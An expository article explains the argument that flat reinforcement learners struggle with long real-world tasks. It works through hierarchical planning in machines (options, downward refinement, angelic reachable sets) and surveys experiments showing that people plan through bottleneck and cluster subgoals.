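# Hierarchical Planning in People and Flat Reinforcement Learning in Machines

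## The argument, and the terms it needs

Hierarchical planning is planning at several levels of detail. Someone who decides to fly to Madrid settles the large steps first, such as the flight and the train to the airport, and works out the small ones on the way or leaves them to habit. Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Researchers call it flat when the program chooses only among its smallest actions, such as a single motor command or keystroke. Several leading researchers have argued that flat learners will do badly in the real world, where tasks take enormous numbers of small actions and people handle them by thinking in large steps.

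Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, put a number on this in 2013. Russell, in *Life*, the slides for a talk at a conference on automated planning, began with a chess problem (White to play and win in two moves) and then treated a human life as a game of the same kind. He assumed a life of 100 years, a body with 640 muscles, and 10 commands a second to each muscle:

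100 × 365 × 24 × 3,600 seconds × 640 muscles × 10 commands a second ≈ 20 trillion commands

Russell counts each muscle separately, so 640 of these commands fall within the same tenth of a second. If one combined command to the whole body counts as a single time step, the same life has about 32 billion steps (3.154 billion seconds, ten steps in each). The slides also estimate that going to SARA, a research symposium, takes about 3 billion commands. At 6,400 commands a second, that is a little under five and a half days, which is about right for a conference plus travel.

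Whether the figure is 20 trillion or 32 billion depends on what counts as one action. A primitive action is the smallest choice an agent can make in a given description of its task. In Russell's description it is a command to one muscle. For a program that operates a computer it may be a keystroke, and for a language model it is a token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. The horizon is the number of decisions between the start of a task and the outcome on which it is scored, so it also depends on the description. An hour's drive to work has 36,000 time steps at ten a second. It has 23 million actions if each muscle gets its own at each step, and perhaps a dozen if the driver counts only the turns.

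### Reinforcement learning, by way of the drive to work

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines a reinforcement learning system as one that starts with a reward function, which scores what happens, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. From experience, the system learns a policy whose total score is as high as possible on average.

The state is whatever in the current situation affects what happens next, such as the car's position and speed, the traffic, the lights, and the time. An action is what the driver does in that state, such as turning the wheel slightly or easing off the accelerator. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A commuter's rewards might be 1 for reaching the office by nine, −100 for a crash, and 0 at every other moment. These rewards are sparse because nearly all of them are 0. A policy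 is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. For example, a driver's policy might include braking when the light ahead turns red.

The return is the total of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 steps cuts a reward to about 37% of its original value, and at ten decisions a second, 100 steps is ten seconds of driving. For the reward for arriving an hour later to keep the same 37%, γ would have to be about 0.99997. Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, so the earlier history adds no information.

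Learning from outcomes means improving the policy by acting and seeing what follows. Many methods keep an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the return to expect after taking action a in state s. The best-known rule for correcting it is Q-learning, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, set out as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

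The term in brackets is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′, minus the earlier estimate. The step size α determines how much of this prediction error is added to the estimate. If a driver steers onto a jammed slip road, the estimate for that turn of the wheel falls. On a later trip, the estimate for the action just before it falls too. In this simplest form of the method, the change moves back one step each time the driver passes that way. A second family of methods, which also needs no map, adjusts the policy directly instead of keeping a table of estimates, so that actions with high returns become more probable.

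Planning needs a model of the world, or something that serves as one. Planning means using a model to compute the consequences of actions and choosing among them without first trying them in the world. For example, a commuter plans when she hears about a traffic jam on the radio, thinks through a route over the bridge that she has never taken, and decides to take it. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) use "world model" for the part that predicts the next state from the present state and an imagined action. With such a model, a planner can start from a desired end state and search for a sequence of actions that leads there. Klissarov and colleagues describe planning as a way to replace experience, which takes time and can be dangerous, with computation.

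Planning is different from thinking in large steps, though writers on this subject often confuse the two. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at Go, planned by looking dozens of moves ahead, using the rules of the game as its model. But each step in its plans was a single move, the smallest choice Go allows, so it was a flat planner. A learner can also take large steps without planning, by pure trial and error, such as driving over the bridge one week and taking the ring road the next. Klissarov and colleagues call an agent flat if it uses no temporally extended actions, meaning actions that last for many time steps. An agent can be flat in this sense with or without a model.

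Anyone who learns by trial and error faces two difficulties. One is exploration, or how a learner comes to try the actions it needs to learn about. Collecting useful data may mean giving up reward for a while. A commuter who always takes the first route that worked never finds out about the route over the bridge. A flat learner usually explores by varying its primitive actions. In driving, these variations are small changes to the steering and pedals, and the car crosses the bridge only if a long series of them happens to take it there. A person explores by deciding to take the bridge today and then driving normally.

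The other difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions caused an outcome. Suppose the commuter arrives twenty minutes late after some 48,000 time steps. Almost all the steering was fine, and the delay came from either one exit or the second cup of coffee at home. The commuter is marked late in the same way in both cases. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a researcher whose experiment fails after thousands of keystrokes. The researcher reviews only a handful of decisions, such as how to prepare the data and which measure to report. Once one of those decisions looks wrong, the researcher has only a short stretch of code to check for a mistyped character.

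### Four premises and a conclusion

Russell put the argument most plainly in an interview from about the time of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. He said that AlphaGo can think 60 or more moves ahead, but just driving to work takes "tens of millions of motor control decisions." People manage by working at dozens of levels, from tiny movements of the steering wheel, through the drive itself and a week-long project with colleagues, to bringing up children. Machines, he said, mostly cannot create such levels or move among them. He called reasoning and planning over long time scales the most important breakthrough that AI still needed.

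On the Mindscape podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell said that looking ahead fifty moves, with each move a motor command to the muscles, would reach about a tenth of a second into the future. By the count on his slides, it would be less than a hundredth of a second. Yet people plan to do a PhD, which takes about a trillion such commands.

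Laid out in order, the argument has four premises.

1. At the level of motor commands, real tasks are extremely long.
2. People cope by planning in abstract steps.
3. Flat trial and error does not cope, above all where a few moments decide the outcome and those moments seldom recur.
4. Current learning systems are flat in the relevant sense.

The conclusion is that current learning systems will fall short in the real world until they plan abstractly.

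The term "abstract steps" in premise 2 covers two habits. Temporal abstraction is treating a long stretch of behaviour as one choice, as when "take the train" stands for an hour of walking, waiting and sitting. State abstraction is describing the situation by only the features that matter for the decision. For example, *Skipper combining spatial and temporal abstraction for better generalization*, an article from the Quebec AI institute Mila, notes that people buying flights for a beach holiday aren't thinking about hotel prices at that moment.

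"Does not cope" in premise 3 means that a flat learner would need far more experience to find the best possible policy than it will ever get. Klissarov and colleagues point out that primitive actions alone can always express that policy, since any long step is a sequence of short ones. So a flat learner could in principle hold a perfect policy for driving to work or doing a PhD.

Decisive moments make the shortage worse. A decisive moment is a decision that affects the final outcome far more than most decisions do. A driver can gradually learn to brake over thousands of red lights, but chooses a career only once or twice and waits years to see the result.

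The phrase "flat in the relevant sense" in premise 4 is open to dispute. A language model produces one token at a time, and by the definition above a token is a primitive action. But the tokens may spell out a plan that the model then follows. Whether such a system is flat depends on whether we judge it by the units of its output or by their content.

Three of the four premises are enough to predict a shortfall: the tasks are long, the method fails on long tasks, and the systems use that method. Only premise 2, the example of people, gives a reason to choose abstract planning as the remedy.

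### Who has held it, and on what evidence it turns

The concern with long steps is older than Russell's count, and some of its strongest advocates are founders of reinforcement learning. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) use the example of a traveller who decides whether a journey to a distant city is worth the expense, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to take a taxi, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift the telephone receiver to the ear. They observe that the conventional formalism cannot represent a course of action that lasts a variable length of time, and propose an extension, called options, that can.

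Richard Sutton still holds the view. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he described people as low-level beings who generate actions rapidly "and yet we have to think at higher levels." Javed, his former student and co-founder, said that the skill of forming new abstractions, learning models and planning with them is "totally missing" in current systems. Sutton made an exception for games and mathematics, where the model is known beforehand. The rules of Go determine what a move does, and a proof-checking language such as Lean determines what a step in a proof does.

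Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, reaches a similar conclusion by considering prediction. In LeCun and Manyika he argues that detailed forecasts go wrong quickly, so a system needs a hierarchy of models to look far ahead, with each higher level dropping some detail in order to predict further. He adds that a pure language model does no search over possible outcomes. In 2022 Russell again named decision-making over long timescales as one of the areas that still needed conceptual breakthroughs. The Mila article describes existing reinforcement learning agents as working either by intuition or by rather shortsighted plans, and argues that this limits how far they can be used in the real world.

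These people agree that something is missing, but differ on what. Russell, who has worked for years on planning with high-level actions, told Mindscape that programs already plan over very long horizons when a person writes the hierarchy for them. One example he gave was a month's schedule for a factory, which involves about 600 million manufacturing operations. He thinks the missing piece is a program that invents the abstract steps itself. He remarked that people mostly do not invent theirs either. Getting a PhD did not always exist as a step, but individuals now inherit it, along with thousands of others, from their culture. Sutton and Javed do not object to inherited knowledge, but they want the agent to keep forming its own abstractions from its own experience. LeCun considers the learned model and the search through it central. A system that took all its abstract steps from human writing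 might fit Russell's description of how people plan but still fail Javed's test.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the argument. Measuring the length of real tasks requires counting, and deciding whether motor commands are the right thing to count. To study how people plan, psychologists and neuroscientists can record which steps people choose, where and how long they hesitate, and what their brains are doing at the time.

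The evidence for the weakness of flat trial and error includes theory, which relates the experience a learner needs to the length of the task, and direct comparisons. For example, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested a flat planner, a two-level planner and several learned policies on the same control problems, with goals up to 75 time steps from the start, compared with at most 25 in earlier work. Because premise 3 is a general statement, a flat learner that masters a long task counts against it, as OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 appears to do.

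Whether current systems are flat depends partly on how engineers build and train them and partly on how far the systems get in long tasks. The date of a claim also matters a good deal. Russell gave his interview when AlphaGo was the natural example of a strong AI system, and he was criticizing programs of that generation. Javed made his criticism in 2026, about systems that can write out a plan in English and then work through it.

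## What makes a plan abstract

A plan is abstract when the planner has chosen some of its steps, such as "go to the airport," without yet choosing how to carry them out. A list of steps in English is not always abstract, since it could name every keystroke. Researchers in automated planning call an abstract step a high-level action and define it by its refinements, which are sequences of more detailed steps that carry it out. Each of those steps may be a primitive action or another high-level action. In an example from Russell's slides, an agent near San Francisco can go to that city's airport or to Oakland's, and one refinement of going to San Francisco's airport is to walk to the station and take the train. According to Hahsler's *Automated Planning*, a set of lecture slides based on Russell's textbook, a high-level action achieves the goal if at least one way of carrying it out does, because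 the agent will get to choose.

### One errand at four levels

The blog post *Hierarchical planning* works through a trip for groceries. At the moment the shopper starts to move, the plan looks like this:

- Get groceries: bike to the supermarket down the street, get vegetables and tofu, come home.
- Bike to the supermarket: put on shoes and a coat, fetch the bike.
- Put on shoes: insert feet into shoes.
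- Insert feet into shoes: activate muscle group 698 at 35% intensity, and so on.

Only the first step in each line is broken down in the line below. The shopper has not decided which aisle to visit first. To plan everything in advance, she would need a separate instruction for each situation that might arise, such as finding the peanut butter on the third shelf or on the second, and each instruction would have to specify her muscle movements.

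The post turns this into a formal design called a context agent. A context is a small Markov decision process with its own states and actions. In the top context of the errand, the states are "at home" and "at the store", and one of the actions is "go to the store". While planning, the agent treats this action as a prediction that it will get from home to the store. Once selected, the action becomes the goal of a more detailed context, with actions like putting on shoes. The agent continues down until it reaches a single muscle command, carries it out, observes the result, and starts again from the top. Contexts can also lead back to each other. If the bike light fails on the way, the agent plans to buy batteries, which leads back to "go to the store" with a different goal. The design would be impractical to run as it stands.

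One reason to plan only the near future in detail, given in Russell's slides, is that decisions over long time scales have large and fairly predictable effects, so an agent can compare them without working out each step. The details of a late step also depend on what happens before it, so planning them early is often wasted effort. If the agent keeps checking its plan as it acts, as Hahsler recommends, it can mark unlikely branches "replan" instead of working them out in advance.

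A planner can't leave every detail until later. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, give the example of someone who chooses a cash-only restaurant and then remembers that his wallet is empty. He immediately sees that he needs to add a trip to the cash machine. He can work backwards because he knows the trip will leave him with cash, and he doesn't have to imagine walking there or typing his code.

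The top level also needs a simpler description of the world. *The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) describes a hiker who is west of a river at sunset, with a camp on the east side. The hiker plans to cross the river and then walk toward the camp. "West of the river" is a state abstraction, because it groups many places that differ in their distance from the water and in the trees around them. "Cross the river" is a temporal abstraction, because it stands for many possible sequences of footsteps. Without these abstractions, the hiker's plan would have to specify each movement, such as turning the left leg 25 degrees and putting it down beside a particular rock.

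Temporal abstraction makes state abstraction easier. Someone who imagines cooking pasta step by step must track whether the tap is running, whether the stove is on, and whether the water is boiling. Botvinick and Weinstein point out that a planner who jumps straight to the plate of cooked pasta can ignore these details, since cooking normally ends with the tap and the stove off.

State abstraction is easy to overlook when a person has supplied it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, received the board as an 8 × 8 array and chose among legal moves. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, contrasts it with a robot that sees the board through a camera and can only drive its motors. The robot would have to work out that three photographs of different chess sets, taken from different angles, show the same position. AlphaZero's primitive actions, which were whole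 chess moves, were also far more abstract than Russell's muscle commands.

### What the levels save

Suppose that a route takes 27 steps, with 3 choices at each step. The number of possible sequences is

3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987

or about 7.6 trillion. At a million sequences a second, checking them all would take 88 days.

Now suppose that the planner works at three levels. At the top, the route consists of three large steps with 3 choices for each, which gives 3³ = 27 sequences to check. The planner picks one. It then splits each large step into three middle-sized steps, which takes three more searches of 27 sequences. Finally it splits each of the nine middle-sized steps into three small ones, which takes nine more:

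(1 + 3 + 9) × 27 = 13 × 27 = 351

The finished route still has 27 small steps. If the planner leaves the later parts abstract, as the shopper did, it searches only once at each level before it starts walking and considers 81 sequences in total.

The gap grows with the length of the route. A route of 81 steps needs a fourth level with 27 more searches, so the total rises to 1,080 sequences, while the flat planner faces 3⁸¹, or about 4 × 10³⁸. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, give the general form. With b choices per step, k steps in each refinement and n levels, the finished plan has kⁿ steps, and the cost is

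bᵏ × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

as against b raised to the power kⁿ for flat search. The cost of hierarchical planning is thus roughly proportional to the length of the plan, while the cost of flat search is exponential in it. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* also contains a proof that the technique can reduce an exponential search to a linear one.

A hierarchical planner saves work by skipping most of the routes, but the best route may be among those it skips. Wolfe, Marthi and Russell warn in *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning* that a purely top-down plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. Russell's slides therefore use a weaker standard, hierarchical optimality, which requires only the best plan that the given hierarchy allows.

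The arithmetic also assumes that the planner can refine each step without disturbing the others. If three of the nine searches at the bottom affect one another, for example, the planner has to solve them together. They cover nine steps, so it must check up to 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences instead of 81. If all nine interact, the planner must again check up to 7.6 trillion sequences.

Decisions in physical tasks often interact. Wolfe and colleagues list the decisions a robot makes when tidying a room: which object to put away next, how to arrange the cupboard, where to park its base, where and how to grasp the object, what angles its joints should take, what path to follow, and how much effort each joint should apply. They note that these decisions are not independent. For example, a robot that picks up a mug by the rim may be unable to slide it onto a low shelf.

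### When no detailed version works

The planner in the 351 example never has to take back a decision, because each abstract plan it picks has a detailed version. Researchers call this the downward refinement property. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, define it to mean that if a problem has a detailed solution, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a detailed one without going back to a higher level. In his slides, Russell calls the property the "Holy Grail" of hierarchical planning, since it lets an agent safely commit to an abstract plan. He also credits Bacchus and Yang with remarking that it is naive to expect the property to hold in general. In their longer report, Bacchus and Yang say that hierarchies do not often have it in practice.

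*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes ABSTRIPS, an early planner that adds detail one level at a time. At the upper levels, planners of this type ignore some preconditions, which are facts that must hold before an action is possible. They then insert steps that make those facts true. A plan to drive to the office might ignore the fact that the car needs a key, and usually the planner can insert "fetch the key". But if the key is locked in the office, no inserted step will help, and the planner has to find another way to get there.

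Bacchus and Yang began their analysis because, in experiments with ABSTRIPS and a related planner, abstraction sped up the search only when most abstract plans had working refinements. In other hierarchies it sometimes made the planner slower. To explain this, they give each abstract plan a probability p of having a working refinement at the next level down. The downward refinement property is the case p = 1. When p is lower, a bad choice near the top can waste a lot of search. If each plan has ten possible refinements and there are two more levels, a top-level plan that can't lead to a working detailed plan has up to 10 middle-level plans and 100 detailed plans beneath it, and the planner may examine many of them before giving up.

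Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, describe how an abstract model can produce a plan that fails when a robot is emptying a dishwasher. The model contains the position of each dish on a three-dimensional grid and allows for noisy cameras and imprecise movements, but it leaves out the exact shapes and angles of the dishes, the racks and the robot's arm. The best plan according to this model may be to pick up a plate when a spatula is blocking every possible grasp. Perfect cameras and motors would not prevent the failure, because the model cannot represent whether a grasp is blocked.

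Srivastava and colleagues see two problems with a natural repair, which is to say that picking up a plate sometimes fails and to give each result a probability. Finding out which results are possible takes the detailed geometry that the model was supposed to avoid. Also, because the model leaves out the arm's path and speed, the possible results of any movement include broken dishes all over the kitchen.

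Leaving out the wrong fact can also break the Markov assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose a block-stacking robot's model omits whether the gripper is holding a block. The effect of "place the block" then depends on whether the robot picked it up earlier, which the present state no longer includes. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance, the assumption still holds if the model omits only facts that no action needs as a precondition. Konidaris describes a different failure, in which a designer divides the world into neat abstract states but the robot has no skill that can take it from one to another.

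### Describing what a step can reach

According to Russell's slides, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proved in 2007 that the downward refinement property always holds if the descriptions of the high-level actions are true. The dishwasher plan fails because the description of "pick up the plate" is false in some situations. But true descriptions are hard to write, because the effect of a high-level action depends on how the agent later decides to carry it out. After "go to San Francisco airport", the agent is at the airport, but its car may be there or at home.

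Their solution was to describe a high-level action by its reachable set, which contains every state the agent could bring about by choosing one refinement or another. For two actions in a row, h₁ and h₂, starting in state s, the set contains everything the agent can reach with h₂ from any state it can reach with h₁. Hahsler writes this as

REACH(s, [h₁, h₂]) = ⋃ REACH(s′, h₂), for all s′ in REACH(s, h₁)

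A plan can succeed if at least one of the states it can reach is a goal state. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe call descriptions of these reachable states angelic, because the agent will settle the uncertainty in its own favour. If a later step needs the car at the airport, the agent can decide to drive there. But the environment settles uncertainty about traffic, so the planner has to prepare for every outcome.

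The exact set of states a plan can reach is often too complicated to write down, so the planner uses two approximations. The upper one contains every state the agent can reach, and perhaps some it can't. The lower one contains only states it can certainly reach. If the upper set contains no goal state, the planner discards the plan without refining it. If the lower set contains one, the planner can commit to the plan, since some refinement of it must reach the goal. Otherwise, it refines the plan further and checks again.

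One test of this uses a simulated warehouse, where a gripper moves blocks between stacks. The gripper can't pass through blocks and can turn around only in the top row. One high-level action is "navigate to a square". Its upper description is that the gripper gets there, facing either way. Its lower description is the same if the target square and the whole top row are free, and otherwise guarantees nothing. Even a small problem with three blocks took 22 primitive steps, because the gripper could not move the block directly.

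The larger problem had a grid of 5 by 8 squares and a plan of 90 steps. After 10,000 seconds, neither a flat planner nor a hierarchical planner without the descriptions had finished. High-level actions were not enough by themselves, because without a description of what an action achieves, a planner has to refine every candidate plan down to primitive actions to find out whether it works.

This was one problem in a small, fully visible world with no chance events, and people had written the hierarchy and the descriptions. Russell listed uncertainty, partial visibility and simultaneous actions as extensions still to be made, and asked where the high-level actions should come from. Logicians have continued the work on guarantees. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) defines sound abstractions, which let an agent refine the steps of its plan one by one without backtracking.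 The paper also defines complete abstractions, in which the abstract theory implies that a sequence of high-level actions reaches the goal whenever some detailed version of that sequence provably does.

### Planning, hierarchy, habit and horizon

Flat and hierarchical agents can both work with or without a model, and Botvinick and Weinstein use this to sort agents into four kinds.

| | Without a model | With a model |
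|---|---|---|
| Flat | A Q-learner that steers a car by stored estimates for each turn of the wheel | AlphaGo, which looks ahead one move at a time |
| Hierarchical | Russell's resource gatherers, which learn by trial and error inside a hand-written routine | The warehouse planner, which predicts what its high-level actions can reach |

Abstract planning, in the sense used in the argument about people, belongs in the lower right cell. The resource gatherers in the lower left are workers in a simple computer game who earn rewards for delivering gold and wood. A programmer has defined gathering wood as choosing a forest, going there, collecting wood, returning to base and dropping it off. The learner finds out by trial and error which forest to choose and which way to walk. The workers act in long steps, but they never imagine a trip before making it.

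A planner can have extended actions without a model that predicts where they end. Botvinick and Weinstein compared three planners for a simulated agent looking for the shortest path to a goal through four rooms connected by doorways. All three could predict the result of a single step. The first planned only in single steps. The second also had ready-made routines for walking to each doorway, but it still had to simulate every step of a routine. The third had the routines and could predict where each would end, so it could plan from doorway to doorway without simulating the steps between. Averaged over 100 runs, the routines alone greatly reduced the number of steps the planner had to simulate, and predicting where they end reduced it further.

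They then gave each planner a 10% chance of losing its place at every step of planning, which ended the attempt. With this limit, the ability to jump could determine whether planning succeeded at all. On the route from the earlier example, a planner that imagines all 27 steps reaches the end 0.9²⁷ of the time, or about 6%, while one that gets there in three jumps succeeds 73% of the time. Human working memory is also limited, so the comparison suggests why people might plan in jumps, although the simulated agents were given their doorway routines and did not have to learn them.

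Jumping ahead can work even when detailed prediction is impossible. A chess player may know accurately how likely she is to beat an opponent without being able to predict any of his moves. Botvinick and Weinstein's planner stores this kind of knowledge for each routine as a list of possible endings with their probabilities, together with the expected time and reward. Buying cinema tickets online, for example, might have a 95% chance of success, a 3% chance that the film is sold out and a 2% chance that the website hangs. Such a forecast fits the options of Sutton, Precup and Singh because an option has a fixed way of behaving, whereas a reachable set suits a high-level action whose refinement the agent has yet to choose.

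A practised motor habit, such as tying a shoelace, is also a long sequence that begins with one choice, but people can perform it without predicting anything. The habit becomes part of a plan when someone chooses it for its result, as the shopper does when she needs her shoes on to leave the house. Botvinick and Weinstein trace this idea to William James, who held in 1890 that people deliberate only now and then, mainly to choose and start habitual sequences. On this view, the traveller can leave her muscles out of her plan because her habits will control them.

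Abstraction is a property of how an agent thinks about a task, not of the task's horizon, whose length depends on how someone has described the task. The hiker's plan had only two steps, and both were abstract. A person who walks 10,000 steps along a straight beach has a long horizon if each step counts as a decision, but has almost nothing to plan.

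## Evidence that people plan through subgoals

Premise 2 of the argument, that people cope with long tasks by planning in abstract steps, seems to match common experience. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati et al., 2020) gives the example of someone who has to get to a shop in Spain, who would think first of a flight and never of contracting a thigh muscle. But people can describe a plan in large steps after working it out in some other way, so psychologists have looked at which steps people choose, where they hesitate, and how their brains respond along the way.

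The idea that behaviour has layers predates the experiments. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists treated a skilled sequence as a chain of reflexes, in which each movement triggers the next. In 1951, the American psychologist Karl Lashley argued that this could not be right. A pianist can make 16 finger strokes a second, which leaves too little time for the feel of one stroke to trigger the next. Typists also sometimes hit a letter that belongs later in the word, so they must have prepared it early. In *Divide and Conquer*, Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues (2013) credit Lashley with replacing the chain of reflexes with a central plan. However, his examples were practised sequences, and premise 2 also covers people working out what to do in new situations.

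### Where to put the bus stop

To study planning in a new situation, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, taught 40 people the layout of an invented town of ten places without showing them a map. For 40 to 55 minutes, participants practised picking out the three neighbours of each place. The town had two halves joined by a single link, and the two places at the ends of the link formed a bottleneck that every trip between the halves went through. The experimenters then told participants that they would make deliveries and earn more by taking fewer steps. Before starting, each participant had to choose a site for a bus stop, which they could ride to from anywhere in town.

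After an adjustment for chance, participants chose bottleneck places first 4.4 times as often as other places. Every place had three neighbours and appeared about equally often in training, so the participants must have worked out the shape of the town. In a similar study that Diuk and colleagues describe, 23 of 40 participants could draw an accurate map at the end, and 18 of those 23 had put the stop at a bottleneck. About 20% would have done so by chance.

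A question about bus stops may prompt people to think about central places, so Solway and colleagues ran two experiments that did not mention bus stops. A single place, the bottleneck, connected the two halves of the town. Ten participants saw all the places on a screen and marked those on the shortest route between two points, in any order. They strongly tended to mark the bottleneck first. They also tended to pick it when asked for any one place on the route. Another 21 people judged whether a given place lay on the shortest route, and their correct answers were faster when it was the bottleneck. By contrast, someone who imagined the route one place at a time would get to the places near the start first.

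The same preference appeared in a puzzle with no geography. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves disks among three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The theory of Solway and colleagues groups the possible positions into three regions by which peg holds the largest disk. Some problems have two equally short solutions, one of which moves the largest disk once and the other twice. A planner that considers every move separately would not prefer either. Of 35 people, 17 mostly chose the solution that crosses between regions once, and 7 mostly chose the other.

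A badly chosen subgoal can be worse than none. Solway and colleagues simulated a learner in four rooms like those Botvinick and Weinstein used. It found the shortest path much sooner than a flat learner when it had ready-made routines for walking to the doorways, but much later when it had routines for walking into the corners. Solway and colleagues therefore define the best hierarchy as the one that lets an agent solve all its tasks in the fewest attempts on average. In their towns, the best hierarchy splits the town at the bottleneck, which computer scientists had already used as a rule of thumb for choosing subgoals in learning machines.

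People notice boundaries between clusters of events even when they have no goal. Diuk and colleagues report an experiment in which participants watched a stream of 15 pictures for 35 minutes and judged whether each one was rotated. Participants didn't know that the order came from a random walk through three clusters of five pictures. When later asked to press a key at natural breaks, they pressed more often when the stream passed from one cluster to another.

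### Subway lines and familiar trips

A Londoner going from Marble Arch to King's Cross can plan to take the Central Line to Oxford Circus and change to the Victoria Line. This plan has two steps, however many stations lie on the way. In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016) tested whether people plan this way. They taught 22 people an invented subway network and analysed data from 20 of them. Two days after training, the participants each made about 89 journeys in a brain scanner, pressing a key to move from one station to the next. The screen showed the names of the current station and the destination, but not the current line.

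At each station, Balaguer and colleagues counted how many stations and line changes remained. When they analyzed both counts together, people responded more slowly when more line changes remained, but the number of remaining stations had no reliable effect. The number of interchange stations on the route had no reliable effect either, so the delay came from changing lines rather than from passing stations where a change was possible. People were also slower when the route forced them to double back, which suggests that they remembered the map's geometry as well as its lines.

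The scans, which measure blood flow as a sign of brain activity, gave a similar result. Activity in two regions of the frontal lobe, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the premotor cortex, was higher when more line changes remained. In the premotor cortex, it fell sharply just after people changed lines but not after they rode straight through an interchange. The pattern of activity in the dorsomedial region also differed between lines, although nothing on the screen identified the line. Activity in other regions, including the hippocampus, tracked how many stations remained. The brain evidently tracks single steps too, but people can know how far away a goal is without planning every stop.

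Balaguer and colleagues taught their participants the hierarchy during training, when each line had its own colour and changing lines took an extra key press and a one-second wait. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people use a hierarchy once they have one, but it does not show how they acquire it. It also reveals little about how the plan first forms, because brain activity when participants learned their destination did not predict the routes they took.

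Tomov and colleagues studied how people form these groups. In their first experiment, 87 participants navigated a subway with ten stations in a ring, numbered here from 1 to 10. The ring had no bottleneck stations, but participants spent most of their training on trips from 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 10 to 7. Tomov and colleagues expected them to group stations on the same trip together, forming the clusters 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10.

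The test was a new trip from station 6 to station 1. Participants had never practised trips starting at 6, except by chance. Both routes around the ring take five steps, but the route through station 5 crosses between clusters once, while the route through station 7 crosses twice. Of the 87 participants, 58 set off towards 5.

Tomov and colleagues then removed station 10, so that the route through 7 took only four steps while the route through 5 still took five. After similar training, 53 of 78 people set off on the longer route. People with other training, including a control group that had practised random trips, did so significantly less often. The clusters had led people to a worse route, a drawback of abstraction that Wolfe, Marthi and Russell described for machine planners.

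A simpler explanation might be that practising the move from 5 to 6 had strengthened the link between those stations in both directions. Another experiment tested this by first training 127 people on trips that put a boundary between 5 and 6. By the end of that stage, 75 of them preferred to go through 7, a majority at the edge of statistical significance. The preference reversed when the training switched to the original trips.

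The effect weakened when people could see the map. With the shorter ring in full view throughout, 52 of 119 people with misleading training took the longer route, compared with 21 of 90 and 22 of 88 in two control groups. Tomov and colleagues suspect that many participants traced both routes by eye, one station at a time. People seem to use flat planning when it is easy, as it is on a visible ring of nine stations.

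### When a subgoal is worth having

Bottlenecks and familiar trips help explain which subgoals people pick, but not why people use subgoals at all. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the resulting route much longer.

A hypothetical town has three places on the west bank of a river (home, bakery and market) and three on the east bank (school, park and library). Each place has a direct path to the other two on its bank, and a bridge connects the market to the school. The shortest route from home to the library takes four steps: market, bridge, school, library.

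Suppose that the planner searches by imagining every one-step route from home, then starting again with every route of up to two steps, and so on until she gets to the library. No route visits the same place twice. The four rounds take 2, 5, 7 and 10 imagined moves, or 24 in total. If she instead plans a route to the bridge first and then one from the bridge to the library, getting to the bridge takes two rounds, with 2 + 5 = 7 imagined moves, and the rest takes 2 + 6 = 8. She finds the same route after imagining only 15 moves.

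Correa and colleagues add the length of the route to the cost of finding it. In this example, each step and each imagined move costs one unit:

| First aim for | Steps walked | Moves imagined | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library itself | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| The bridge | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| The market | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| The bakery | 5 | 26 | 31 |

The bridge is the best of these subgoals. The bakery is worse than having no subgoal, because it adds a step to the walk and leaves the planner as far from the library as she was at home.

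In their notation, the reward for planning from a place s to a subgoal z is

R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) × [ R(π) − t ]

Here π is the route the search finds, R(π) is minus its length, and t is the time the search takes. The sum is an average over everything the search might do. The value of being at s, on the way to a goal g, is then

V(s) = max [ R(s, z) + V(z) ]

with V(g) = 0. The maximum runs over all the available subgoals and the goal itself, so the planner can always ignore the subgoals. The last step is to average this value over all the trips a person might make in the town. The best set of subgoals is the one with the highest average.

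Whether a subgoal is good depends on how the planner searches. Someone who wanders at random until she reaches the goal does worse with a subgoal, since she may well get there without passing through the subgoal.

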